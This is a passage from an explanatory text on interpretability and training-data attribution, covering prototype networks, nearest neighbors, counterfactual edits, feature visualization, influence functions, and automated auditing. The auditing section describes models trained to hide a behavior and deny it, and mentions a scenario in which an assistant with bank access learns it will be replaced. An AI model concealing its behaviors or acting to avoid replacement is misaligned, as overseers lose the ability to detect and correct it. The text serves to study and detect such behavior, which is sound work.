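The prototypes start as arbitrary vectors, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. Two extra terms in the loss draw the patches of each training image toward prototypes of the right species and push them away from the others. A prototype may still end up at a point that matches no real photograph, so the training program then moves each one to the nearest patch from a real training image of the same species. In the example, training might leave the clay-colored prototype at (0.78, 0.23), and this step would move it to (0.8, 0.2), the vector of an actual sparrow's head. Finally, the program adjusts the weights in the last layer, pushing the weights between each prototype and other species toward zero. This discourages the network from classifying a bird as one species because it doesn't look like another.

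ProtoPNet's prototypes are retrieved examples because they are moved onto real patches. An earlier prototype network used a second network to draw its prototypes, but according to Chen and colleagues, the drawings were not realistic when the network was trained on natural photographs. ProtoPNet can instead show a crop from a training photograph. Chen and colleagues also prove that moving the prototypes leaves a correct prediction unchanged if no prototype moves far and the leading species is far enough ahead.

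The main claim for prototype networks is that the explanation is the computation itself. A person who sees that a bird's head matched a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.50, and its wing a stored wing with 4.39, is seeing numbers the network added up to reach its answer. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design and anyone can check them, but the third does not follow, because an ordinary opaque network still turns the image patches into vectors and may place two patches close together for reasons a person looking at them would never guess.

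ProtoPNet lost little accuracy compared with ordinary networks. Chen and colleagues built it on six convolutional networks, and its accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above the ordinary version's to 3.5 points below. A combination of three ProtoPNets reached 84.8% accuracy, close to the best bird classifiers of the time, but gave readers three times as many prototypes to look through.

### Prototypes in a language model

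A bird classifier chooses among 200 answers once per picture, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at every step. Copying ProtoPNet directly would require a weight for every pair of token and prototype. With 50,000 tokens and 16,384 prototypes, that is more than 800 million extra weights. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a design called PRISM, whose prototypes are vectors of the same kind as the model's final activations. The prototypes add only 26 million parameters in the paper's largest model, which has about 1.6 billion.

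At each step, the model computes a final activation vector z, as any language model does. PRISM measures how closely z points in the same direction as each prototype, sets negative similarities to zero and keeps the highest few, 32 in the largest model. It then writes z as a sum of these prototypes, each multiplied by its similarity a, plus a remainder r:

z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

The output layer multiplies z by a table of weights W to give every possible next token a score. Multiplying a sum is the same as multiplying its parts, so the scores split in the same way:

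Wz = a₁Wp₁ + a₂Wp₂ + … + Wr

Each prototype therefore favors a fixed set of tokens, and an investigator can see how much it contributed to any of them. For example, Ley and colleagues trained a model on simple children's stories and had it continue a sentence about how a broken thing "can be fixed with a little". One prototype mainly supported the word "bit", as in "a little bit". Another supported "love", "care" and "effort", and the training passages near it were about those things.

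The equation holds for any set of vectors as long as r makes up the difference, so it explains the output only if r is small and the prototypes resemble real activations. PRISM adds loss terms to encourage both. In the model trained on children's stories, removing the remainder raised the loss by 0.64, while removing the prototypes raised it by 8.1. The terms that draw prototypes toward real text increased their average similarity to the closest real activation from 0.18 to 0.99, and the model's prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an ordinary model that was already trained, the similarity never exceeded 0.47. A developer who wants prototypes that closely resemble real activations probably has to build the model with them from the start.

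Each PRISM prototype is the center of a neighborhood of similar passages, and PRISM doesn't move it onto an individual training example. Ley and colleagues reason that a single passage represents the whole pattern poorly, because it has only one next word when many could have followed. The real examples for a prototype are the passages in which it is most active. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a short label for each prototype from these passages and the tokens the prototype favors. For instance, a prototype labeled "currency completion" is active in a sentence about bribery that breaks off after "over 1 trillion", and it favors "dollars" and "euros".

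Such a prototype explains only one token and covers only the last layer. If the savings assistant were a PRISM model and wrote "borrow", the investigator might see training passages about loans, but whatever led the model to give risky advice probably happened in earlier layers. Ley and colleagues leave prototypes for earlier layers and whole documents to future work.

How much performance PRISM loses depends on the training data. Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models of the same size on seven benchmarks, with both trained on 10 billion tokens. On a collection of educational web pages, PRISM's average score was 1.3 points lower in the two smallest models and 2.1 points lower in the next size up, but almost the same at 1.6 billion parameters. On a second collection, the largest PRISM model scored 2.35 points lower and needed about 50 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's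 average at 10 billion. There is no ordinary model trained on 50 billion tokens for comparison, so the gap at that point is unknown.

In return, a developer can change the model's behavior without further training. Ley and colleagues identified 86 prototypes that favored sexual vocabulary and suppressed their contributions while the model wrote. On a scale from 0 to 2, an LLM judge's average score for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15, and its score for text quality hardly changed. These prototypes clearly affect what the model writes, but it would take a retraining test to show whether the passages near them taught the model to write that way. Ley and colleagues leave such tests to future work as well.

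### Neighbors in an ordinary model

Most models have no prototypes, but an investigator can still find which real cases a model processes similarly. She runs every training example through the model and stores the activations from one layer, often the last. Then she runs the new input through the model and finds the training examples whose stored activations are closest to the new input's. Researchers call these examples its nearest neighbors.

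Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, did this with BERT, an early language model. They had trained it to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one case, the first sentence described a jump by someone in a white shirt and an orange shirt, and the second stated that a man's feet were not touching the ground. The second follows from the first, but BERT classified the pair as a contradiction. The pair's four nearest neighbors were all contradictions that mentioned colors, mostly of clothes, and none was about jumping. This suggested that BERT had learned to associate colors with contradiction. A different method, which scores each input word's importance, also picked out the color words.

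Rajani and colleagues describe neighbors as the training examples responsible for a prediction, but a short distance between two vectors can't establish that. They also tested the dataset as a whole by retraining BERT without the 10% of its 1,666 training examples that the search retrieved most often. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number of random examples. Frequent neighbors therefore matter more to the model than other examples do, but the test doesn't establish that those four examples caused the mistake about the jump.

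Neighbors can also determine the prediction. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019) describes Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a method that classifies an input by the labels of the training examples nearest to it instead of using the model's own output. When *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) applied it to text, the program looked up 75 neighbors at each layer. Rajani and colleagues use neighbors to classify only when BERT's confidence is below a threshold. They weight each neighbor's vote in proportion to exp(−d²/T), where d is its distance from the input and T is a constant, so closer neighbors count for more. If T = 1 and the squared distances to two neighbors are 1 and 2, the neighbors get 73% and 27% of the vote. In those cases the retrieved examples produce the answer, as they do in a prototype network.

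The same comparison works for text that a model writes. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on its answers to math problems with its activations on documents from different parts of its training data. They forced the answers to begin with certain words. The openings that led to the most correct answers also led to answers with a larger share of nearest neighbors from worked examples of reasoning. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph caused a lasting increase in similarity to worked examples and raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%. When "Okay" was inserted at the third paragraph or later, the similarity rose only briefly and accuracy fell. Comparisons like this can suggest which part of a dataset to examine first, but Wang, Dravid and colleagues describe the link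 between activations and document types only as a correlation.

An investigator can start from part of the model instead of an input. She picks one unit (a single number among the activations), runs many real texts or images through the model, and looks at those that make that number highest. If the top texts all urge people to borrow and invest, and the unit is also active when the assistant answers the saver, she has a first guess about what the unit responds to.

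Chen and colleagues similarly checked ProtoPNet's prototypes by finding the real image patches closest to each one. The closest patches to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those closest to another were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. When the patches came from a mixture of species, the prototype usually represented background, and the program could remove it. But they warn against treating the top examples for a unit in an ordinary network as prototypes. Those examples take no part in the network's computation, so an explanation that relies on them may not be faithful to the decision. The top examples also leave out everything that activates the unit only moderately.

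### An agent's past episodes

A single similar case is less informative when the model is an agent that takes many actions in a row. *TREX* (2026) points out that an agent's decision usually results from a sequence of experiences, which is why researchers tend to explain agents with trajectories. A trajectory records an agent's observations, actions and rewards.

In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) trace an agent's action to the trajectories it learned from. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns entirely from recorded trajectories. A sequence model turns each trajectory into a vector, and a clustering program groups similar ones. In a simple grid game, the results included clusters such as "falling into the lava". For each cluster, they train a new agent on all the other data. To explain an action, they put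 the new agents in the same situation and see which choose the action most unlike the original one. If several clusters qualify, they pick the one whose removal changes the dataset least. The user sees the three trajectories from the chosen cluster that best match the situation. In the grid game, one explanation included a trajectory that never came near the agent's position. A search for similar situations alone could have missed that trajectory.

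Unlike the other methods here, this one involves a causal claim, because it includes a retraining test. However, the test covers the cluster, and the final three trajectories are chosen because they look similar. The results were also less specific in a harder game. In the grid game, the retrained agents disagreed with the original in only 2% to 14% of situations, so a disagreement was informative. In Seaquest, a video game about a submarine, each of the eight retrained agents chose a different action from the original in roughly nine out of ten situations, whichever cluster was missing. The rule for choosing among several clusters may therefore have largely determined which one was used as the explanation. The two clusters whose removal changed the dataset least accounted for 57% of the explanations.

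Another problem is that one long trajectory may contain several behaviors. Deshmukh and colleagues cut the Seaquest recordings into pieces of 30 steps. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for meaningful segments and attributes actions to those. Attribution is harder still when agents gather their own experience during training, since removing one early rollout would change how the agent behaves and therefore what it experiences next. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends data attribution to this setting, which is closer to how developers train language models with reinforcement learning.

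Other methods ignore training and select moments from what the finished agent does. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare this to the highlight videos from which sports scouts judge players. Watching an agent for hours is tedious, and most of what it does is uninteresting. Their program looks for states, or situations, in which the choice of action matters a lot. It uses the agent's Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s:

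importance of s = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

A Pac-Man agent next to a ghost might estimate that turning left is worth 900 points and going straight on is worth 100. The importance of that state is the difference, 800. In an empty corridor, where the two directions are worth 510 and 500, the importance is only 10. The program runs 50 simulated games and keeps five clips of 40 steps around the most important states. A second version avoids clips that are too similar. People who watched these clips were better at picking the stronger of two agents than people who watched random clips.

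The agent's own estimates determine which moments count as important, and Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent's estimates may miss states that people would care about. This could hide misalignment. An agent that gives no weight to harming someone would rate a harmful action about the same as a harmless one, so the program might leave that moment out. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that summaries of two very different agents can look similar if the agents act alike in the most important states.

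If an assistant already has users, its logs record real conversations, so the developer doesn't need simulations. The investigator could search the logs for "emergency fund", but she would miss savers who wrote "rainy-day money". Comparing activations could find those too. She could also have an LLM judge score every conversation for reckless financial advice, which takes more computation but doesn't depend on the wording. If she draws the conversations at random, she can estimate how often the assistant gives this advice, which she can't do from a prototype or a neighbor. But logs contain only the situations that users created.

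She could also use the logs to collect cases on both sides, as lawyers do, and compare savers who got reckless advice with savers who got sound advice. If most of the first group had said they were willing to take risks and few of the second group had, that remark would be a plausible trigger. But people who say this may also differ in other ways, such as naming particular investments or writing as if they had already made up their minds. To find out whether the remark itself matters, she would have to run the assistant on an edited prompt.

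## The case for synthesizing inputs

To test the saver's remark about risk, the investigator deletes only that sentence and runs the assistant on both versions of the message many times, because its answers vary by chance. If 45 of 50 answers to the original message recommend borrowing to invest, and only 5 of 50 to the edited one do, the remark makes a large difference to the assistant's answers for this message.

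The main argument for synthesizing inputs is that real data rarely contain close pairs with opposite outcomes. Keane and Smyth found few even in simple tables. An investigator who writes her own inputs decides what differs between them. She can also test situations that no user has created yet. This is useful because a developer has no logs before a product's release, and some of the most worrying behavior might appear only in rare circumstances, such as when an assistant with access to a company's bank account learns that the company plans to replace it. For most of this work, the investigator needs neither the training data nor the model's weights.

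A result from a synthesized input is also harder to dispute than an estimate. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) points out that a counterfactual shows what the model does with an input. Many methods that score the importance of each feature instead fit a simpler model to the real one and explain the simpler model, which may not match the original. If the assistant gives sound advice when the sentence is missing, people can see that directly without trusting an approximation.

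### The closest input that changes the output

An investigator who doesn't know which detail to change can have a program search for it. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input x′, and y′ is the output the investigator wants to see. The first term is zero when the model gives exactly that output. The second term is the distance between the two inputs, so it favors small changes. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. If λ is too low, the search can settle on an input that is close to x but whose output is still too far from y′, so the program raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough.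 The program can follow gradients, as in training, and it starts from several random inputs because a single search may get stuck.

For example, a bank could score applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and lend to anyone who scores at least 25. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 30 − 20 = 10, so the bank refuses him. He would reach 25 with an income of £45,000, with a debt of £2,500, or with smaller changes to both. Which of these is closest depends on how the program measures distance.

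Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A change then counts for less if the feature varies a lot from person to person. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debt, raising the applicant's income by £15,000 counts as 15/10 = 1.5, and cutting his debt by £7,500 counts as 7.5/3 = 2.5. The table compares this measure with two simpler ones.

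| Change | Total change, in thousands of pounds | Sum of squared changes | Changes divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 15 | 225 | **1.5** |
| Debt falls to £2,500 | **7.5** | 56.25 | 2.5 |
| Income rises to £33,000 and debt falls to £4,000 | 9 | **45** | 2.3 |

Each measure favors different advice for the same applicant under the same bank rule. The squared measure spreads the change over both features because it penalizes one large change more than two moderate ones. The other two concentrate the change in one feature, which makes the explanation easier to read.

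The example also shows why λ has to rise. With the MAD measure, y′ = 25 and λ = 0.01, the best x′ has an income of only £40,000, which gives a score of 20, so the bank would still refuse the loan. With λ = 1, the search reaches £44,950.

Wachter and colleagues saw similar effects in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and a better predicted grade than most. With the plain squared distance, the closest version of this student with an average predicted grade had an impossible grade average of −1.6. That distance counts a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in exam score, even though grades span a much narrower range. With the MAD measure, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

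For both Black students among the five examples, the closest counterfactual also changed their race to white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues note that race may still have mattered to those predictions, because a counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a prediction depends. Likewise, if the closest edit to the saver's message changes the amount of money and leaves the remark about risk alone, the investigator shouldn't conclude that the remark was irrelevant.

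### Several counterfactuals, and ones a person can act on

Showing several different counterfactuals makes the explanation depend less on one choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues suggested keeping the results from different random starts, but these often turn out to be nearly identical. DiCE, the method that Mothilal and colleagues introduced, searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together and rewards them for being different:

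(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det K

The first two terms serve the same purposes as in the earlier formula, except that the loss stops falling once an output is safely past the cutoff, so recommending an enormous income doesn't reduce it further. K is a table with the entry 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)) for each pair of counterfactuals, and its determinant, det K, measures how varied the set is. For two counterfactuals at distance D, det K = 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is zero if they are identical. In the loan example, the version that changes only income and the version that changes only debt differ by 1.5 on one feature and 2.5 on the other. DiCE averages over features, so D = 2 and det K = 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89.

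Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, credit, loans and bail, and asked for up to ten counterfactuals per person. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were distinct and changed the prediction, while methods without the diversity term increasingly returned duplicates or failures. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original person. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still uses DiCE as a standard baseline.

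A varied set of counterfactuals can still contain useless advice. The income data included a single 22-year-old woman who had finished high school and worked 45 hours a week in a service job. The model predicted she earned no more than $50,000. In one counterfactual she had a professional degree, worked 57 hours a week and was married. In another she was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Mothilal and colleagues think marriage appears because married people in the data tend to earn more, which doesn't mean marrying would raise her pay.

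*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) rules out such advice before the search begins. It specifies which features a person can change and in which direction, so that age is fixed and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the bank's rule does, its program finds the easiest permitted change or proves that none exists. If the loan applicant lives on a fixed pension, that change would be to reduce his debt to £2,500. If the bank raised its cutoff to 35, even paying off the whole debt would leave him with a score of 30, and the program would show that he has no way to get the loan. An ordinary counterfactual search that finds nothing doesn't prove this, because it may have missed a possible change.

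Changing one feature in real life may also change others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual describes where a person needs to get to, but not how to get there. They propose searching for the smallest action that would get the person there, using a causal model to work out each action's consequences. If the loan applicant used a quarter of any extra income to pay off debt, he would need a raise of only £10,000, since his debt would fall to £7,500 and his score would be 40 − 15 = 25. Wachter and colleagues avoid causal models, partly because accurate ones are hard to build. They add that treating features as independent makes sense when someone is looking for errors in the data. If the bank recorded the applicant's debt incorrectly, correcting the record wouldn't change his income.

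An investigator usually has even less reason to restrict the search to changes a person could make. In the bail data, one counterfactual was that a defendant would have received bail if he had been Caucasian. He can't act on that, but somebody checking the model for racial bias needs to know it. The investigator could likewise give the saver a different age or nationality to see whether the assistant treats him differently.

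### Keeping edited images realistic

When the same search looks for the smallest change to a photograph that makes an image classifier give another answer, it tends to alter many pixels by amounts too small for a person to see. Researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations and use them to attack classifiers. Wachter and colleagues explain informally that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. To be useful, a counterfactual image has to be realistic as well as close to the original.

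Researchers therefore combine the search with a generative model that has learned what real images look like. A diffusion model, for example, learns to remove noise from images and can create a new one by starting from noise and removing it in many steps. *FiRe* (2026) describes how an earlier method, DiME, uses the classifier's gradients to steer these steps toward the desired class. The diffusion model keeps the image realistic as the gradients change it.

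Steering this way is fragile because the classifier has to work on noisy images, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026). That paper builds the classifier into the generator, with a layer of human-readable concepts that users can switch on and off. This seems better suited to a new classifier than to one already in use. Steering can also alter the whole picture, and then a viewer can't tell which part mattered. *MaskDiME* (2026) confines the edits to regions relevant to the decision, and *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) chooses the region with a separate method that highlights what the classifier relied on.

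### Rewriting text

Text doesn't change smoothly, since no word lies a tenth of the way from "small" to "large", and most random substitutions produce nonsense. Language models can write more natural edits. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences so that it could rewrite a sentence in a requested way. A user can ask for a type of edit, such as a negation or an insertion, and leave a blank where the change should go. For "It is great for kids", a person would probably think of "not great", while Polyjuice also generates "great for no one".

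Wu and colleagues applied Polyjuice to a model that classifies whether two questions mean the same thing. The model was 98.2% confident that two questions about helping a friend with depression were duplicates. When Polyjuice changed "friend" to "woman" in one of them, the model no longer classified them as duplicates, even though a standard method for scoring the importance of words had given "friend" a low score. The method gave "in depression" a high score, but changing "who is in depression" to "who is suicidal" did not change the answer. Edits that leave the answer unchanged are also useful because they show what the model ignores.

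People may miss such behavior even when they look for it. Thirteen graduate students with experience in model explanation saw the word scores and tried about six edits of their own per example. They then predicted the model's answers to Polyjuice edits that Wu and colleagues had selected because the results contradicted the word scores. They were wrong 45% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The experiment shows that trying a few edits by hand can leave important gaps in people's understanding of a model, though it doesn't measure how well they predict the model in general, because the edits were chosen to be surprising.

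Polyjuice can also test whether one result is part of a pattern. Wu and colleagues studied a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They had Polyjuice negate the second sentence in 895 examples that the model had correctly labeled "neutral". Adding "not" or "n't" changed the label to "contradiction" about 43% of the time. Starting the sentence with "No", as in "No woman is looking out the window", did so 92.8% of the time. Deleting remarks about risk from hundreds of different questions to the savings assistant would likewise reveal much more than the single edit.

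Larger language models no longer need special training for this. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asks GPT-4o for the smallest change that reverses a sentence's sentiment, such as changing "I love this movie" to "I dislike this movie". But these edits often fail to change the prediction of the model being explained, because the model that writes them has no information about what that model responds to.

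*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) therefore lets the writer try again. The writer proposes an edit, and the program runs the model under investigation on the edited text. If the prediction stays the same, the writer gets feedback and revises. The feedback can be the model's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most or a written critique. The loop ends when the prediction changes, since further revisions could reverse the change. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B edited news articles to change the topic that a BERT classifier assigned to them. A single request succeeded 41.6% of the time, compared with 90% for iFlip with written critiques and 97.5% with all the feedback combined.

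The edits also became larger. Average similarity in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.707 with a single request to 0.527 with critiques and 0.460 with combined feedback. A high success rate is informative only if the edits stay small, because the classifier should give a different answer when the writer turns a sports story into a business story.

One way to measure this is to count edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) divides the number of insertions, deletions and replacements by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from one. If the saver's message has 50 words, deleting the ten-word sentence about risk gives 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. Replacing only "significant" with "small" gives 0.98. If both edits led to sound advice, the second would be more informative, because it would show that the assistant responds to how much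 risk the saver accepts. But unlike in the loan example, the investigator can't be sure she has found the smallest change, because nobody can try every possible message.

She might also ask the assistant what change to the message would have led to different advice. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests such answers by running the model on its own suggestion in a new conversation, and finds them unreliable. She would therefore still need to test the assistant's suggestion, as she would any other edit.

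### Inputs made from scratch

All these methods start from a real input. Feature visualization can instead start from random noise and build an image that strongly activates one unit in a network. The program computes how the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, adjusts all the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats this many times. The same procedure works for a whole layer or for one of a classifier's possible answers.

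Synthesizing images is useful even when real ones are available, because the real images that activate a unit most may share several properties, only one of which causes the activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that optimization separates this cause from the properties that merely accompany it. If the top images for a unit all show dogs on grass, an optimized image with fur and no grass suggests that the unit responds to the fur.

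A single optimized image can mislead as well. One unit's image contained eyes and downward curves, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimized several images together, adding a term that rewarded differences between them, much as DiCE does. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mainly responded to the texture of fur. Real images supported this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit's varied images showed cats, foxes and cars, so no single description fitted it.

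Without restrictions, optimization produces fine, noisy patterns that excite the unit but don't resemble anything recognizable, for much the same reason that adversarial perturbations work. Researchers suppress these patterns by blurring the image, shifting it slightly between steps or using a generative model to keep it realistic. *Feature Visualization* places these restrictions on a spectrum from unrestricted optimization to real dataset images. Stronger restrictions make the images more realistic, but a viewer may no longer be able to tell which parts reflect the unit and which come from the generative model. Even a realistic image may not show how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

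A program can't adjust a word by a tiny amount, so for text it can use gradients to estimate which word substitutions would raise the activation most, run the model on the most promising ones, keep the best and repeat. The result is often a string of unrelated words, the textual equivalent of the noisy patterns. Adding a penalty for improbable text makes the result more readable but leaves the same uncertainty about where its content comes from. If a unit is active when the assistant advises the saver, such a search might produce phrases about doubling money quickly. The investigator could then put those phrases into ordinary questions and see whether the advice changes.

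### Models that write the scenarios

An investigator studying one of today's language models can delegate much of this work to another language model. The auditing model writes a situation, plays the user, reads the responses of the target (the model being studied) and chooses what to try next. This method doesn't require the target's gradients, and the auditing model can continue a conversation for many turns, which matters if the target misbehaves only after it has more information about the user.

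*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this approach. Petri, an auditing agent released in 2025, turns each of a set of short written instructions, called seeds, into a conversation with the target. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it with 106 seeds per target and kept the 50 conversations rated most concerning or bizarre. An investigator studying the savings assistant might write a seed such as "Pose as someone with little money to spare and ask what to do with it." Petri could turn this into conversations with a student, a widow who has just received an insurance payment and a father saving for an operation.

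The other version is an investigator agent. Sheshadri and colleagues built one from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and used it to examine models they had trained to have a hidden behavior and not to admit it. The agent can write the target model's system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), send it messages and continue the conversation. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent lists up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another model checks whether any of them is right.

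Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent tools that widen the search. With one, the agent describes what it wants to test, a second model writes varied prompts, and the program runs the target on them and returns the prompts and responses. Another tool, called prefilling, makes the target begin its response with chosen words. For instance, the agent could have the target start with "The best thing to do with your emergency fund is" to make it commit to a recommendation. The continuation is evidence of what the target can produce, but the target might never have started that way without help. How often agents find the hidden behavior depends strongly on their tools and on how the target was trained.

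Once an auditor has found a bad response, it can vary the details of the input to learn what the response depends on. Changing one detail at a time is not always enough. For example, the saver might have written both that he accepts significant risks and that he wants to get rich quickly. If either remark is enough to trigger the advice, deleting just one changes nothing, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that neither matters. It should therefore test the input with both remarks, with only the first, with only the second and with neither. It should also repeat the most striking comparisons with new samples, because if it tries a hundred small edits, a few will seem to matter by chance.

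In the running case, the auditor might find that deleting every remark about risk hardly changes the advice, as could happen with a model trained on Africa and Mani's data. The auditor could then change the topic. If the assistant also told people to ignore chest pain or stop taking their medicine, the auditor would know that the problem extends beyond finance, which no edit to the saver's message could have revealed.

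But the auditor can only find behavior that its scenarios provoke. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Petri's default seeds are mostly about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so a developer who used only those might never ask the assistant about savings. The investigator could take questions from logs of real conversations and have the auditor write variations on them, so that the scenarios start from situations customers bring to the assistant.

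## Does removing the retrieved training data change the behavior?

An investigator who names a training document as the source of the savings advice is claiming that the assistant would have answered differently without it. The retraining test can check this claim. Attribution methods only estimate that test's result, and researchers disagree about how good the estimates are. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) write in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that current methods are still too unreliable for practical use.

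### Comparing predictions with retrained models

A common way to grade an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and train a model on each subset. For each subset, they add up the scores that the method gave to its documents and use the sum as the method's prediction of how strongly the resulting model will show the behavior. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and how strongly the retrained models actually showed the behavior. It is 1 if the two orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

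For example, a method could score four documents, A, B, C and D, at 5, 3, 1 and 0 for their contribution to risky advice. Researchers then train four models, each on two of the documents.

| Training documents | Sum of scores | Risky answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 70% |
| A and C | 6 | 40% |
| B and D | 3 | 50% |
| C and D | 1 | 10% |

The predicted order is right except that the two middle models are swapped. If there are m models and d is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)). Here that gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

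The score depends only on the order of the four models, so it would still be 0.8 if they had given risky advice 7%, 4%, 5% and 1% of the time. It also tests large removals, because each model is missing half the data. A method could predict the effects of those removals well and still fail to predict what would happen if the investigator deleted one document.

### Differences between training runs

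Training is partly random, so two runs on the same documents produce different models. Attribution methods have traditionally not accounted for this, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*.

Variation between runs can easily hide the effect of one document. Suppose the assistant's rate of risky answers has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across runs, and deleting a certain document lowers the average rate by 0.1 points. The investigator would need about 3,200 runs with the document and 3,200 without it for the effect to be twice the standard error of her estimate. If she deleted a batch of documents that lowered the average by 10 points, one run with the batch and one without it would probably be enough to notice the effect.

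Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting how the whole distribution of outcomes depends on the data. Some training examples change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. With a certain document in the data, every training run might produce an assistant that gives risky advice 20% of the time. Without it, half the runs might produce an assistant that never gives risky advice, and the other half one that gives it 40% of the time. Comparing averages would show no effect, but the difference would matter a great deal to the developer, who releases only one model.

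### Early doubts about influence functions

Koh and Liang showed that influence functions could predict the effect of retraining for a small neural network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this held for larger networks. For each network, they took the handwritten digit with the highest loss and found the 40 training images with the most influence on it. They then trained the finished network a little further without each image in turn. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.87 for the small network but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one.

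The estimates also depended on details of training unrelated to any particular example. In a tiny network that classified flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it.

Basu and colleagues tried two test images on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and the correlation was below 0.15 for both. They then trained the original model for two more passes through the data without removing anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other, changes that could be larger than the effect of removing a photograph. The low correlations may therefore reflect a noisy test as much as a bad formula, and they suggested testing groups of examples instead.

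Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) gave a different explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They found that the formula and the retraining test mostly measure different things. Retraining normally starts from scratch, while the formula describes small changes to the finished model. Damping also keeps the weights near their old values. And because developers tend to stop training early, a model trained further without one example changes partly because of the extra training. These differences accounted for most of the mismatch in every neural network they tested. The errors in the calculation itself, from extrapolating along a straight line and approximating the inverse Hessian, were much smaller.

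They then compared the formula with the quantity it does estimate, the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model to fit one example less well. For a simple network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.22 when they continued training without the example and to −0.55 when they retrained from scratch. Since they removed only 20 random examples, one at a time, chance probably contributed to the last two figures.

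Bae and colleagues argue that this other quantity is good enough for most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabeled examples. It may even be better for understanding a model, since it leaves out the effect of extra training. That is a fair defense if the investigator wants a list of documents to read, but it doesn't help a developer who plans to delete those documents and train a new assistant from scratch, because the formula matched the result worst in that case. The error from the straight-line approximation also grew sharply as they removed more examples at once.

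### What the influential examples contain

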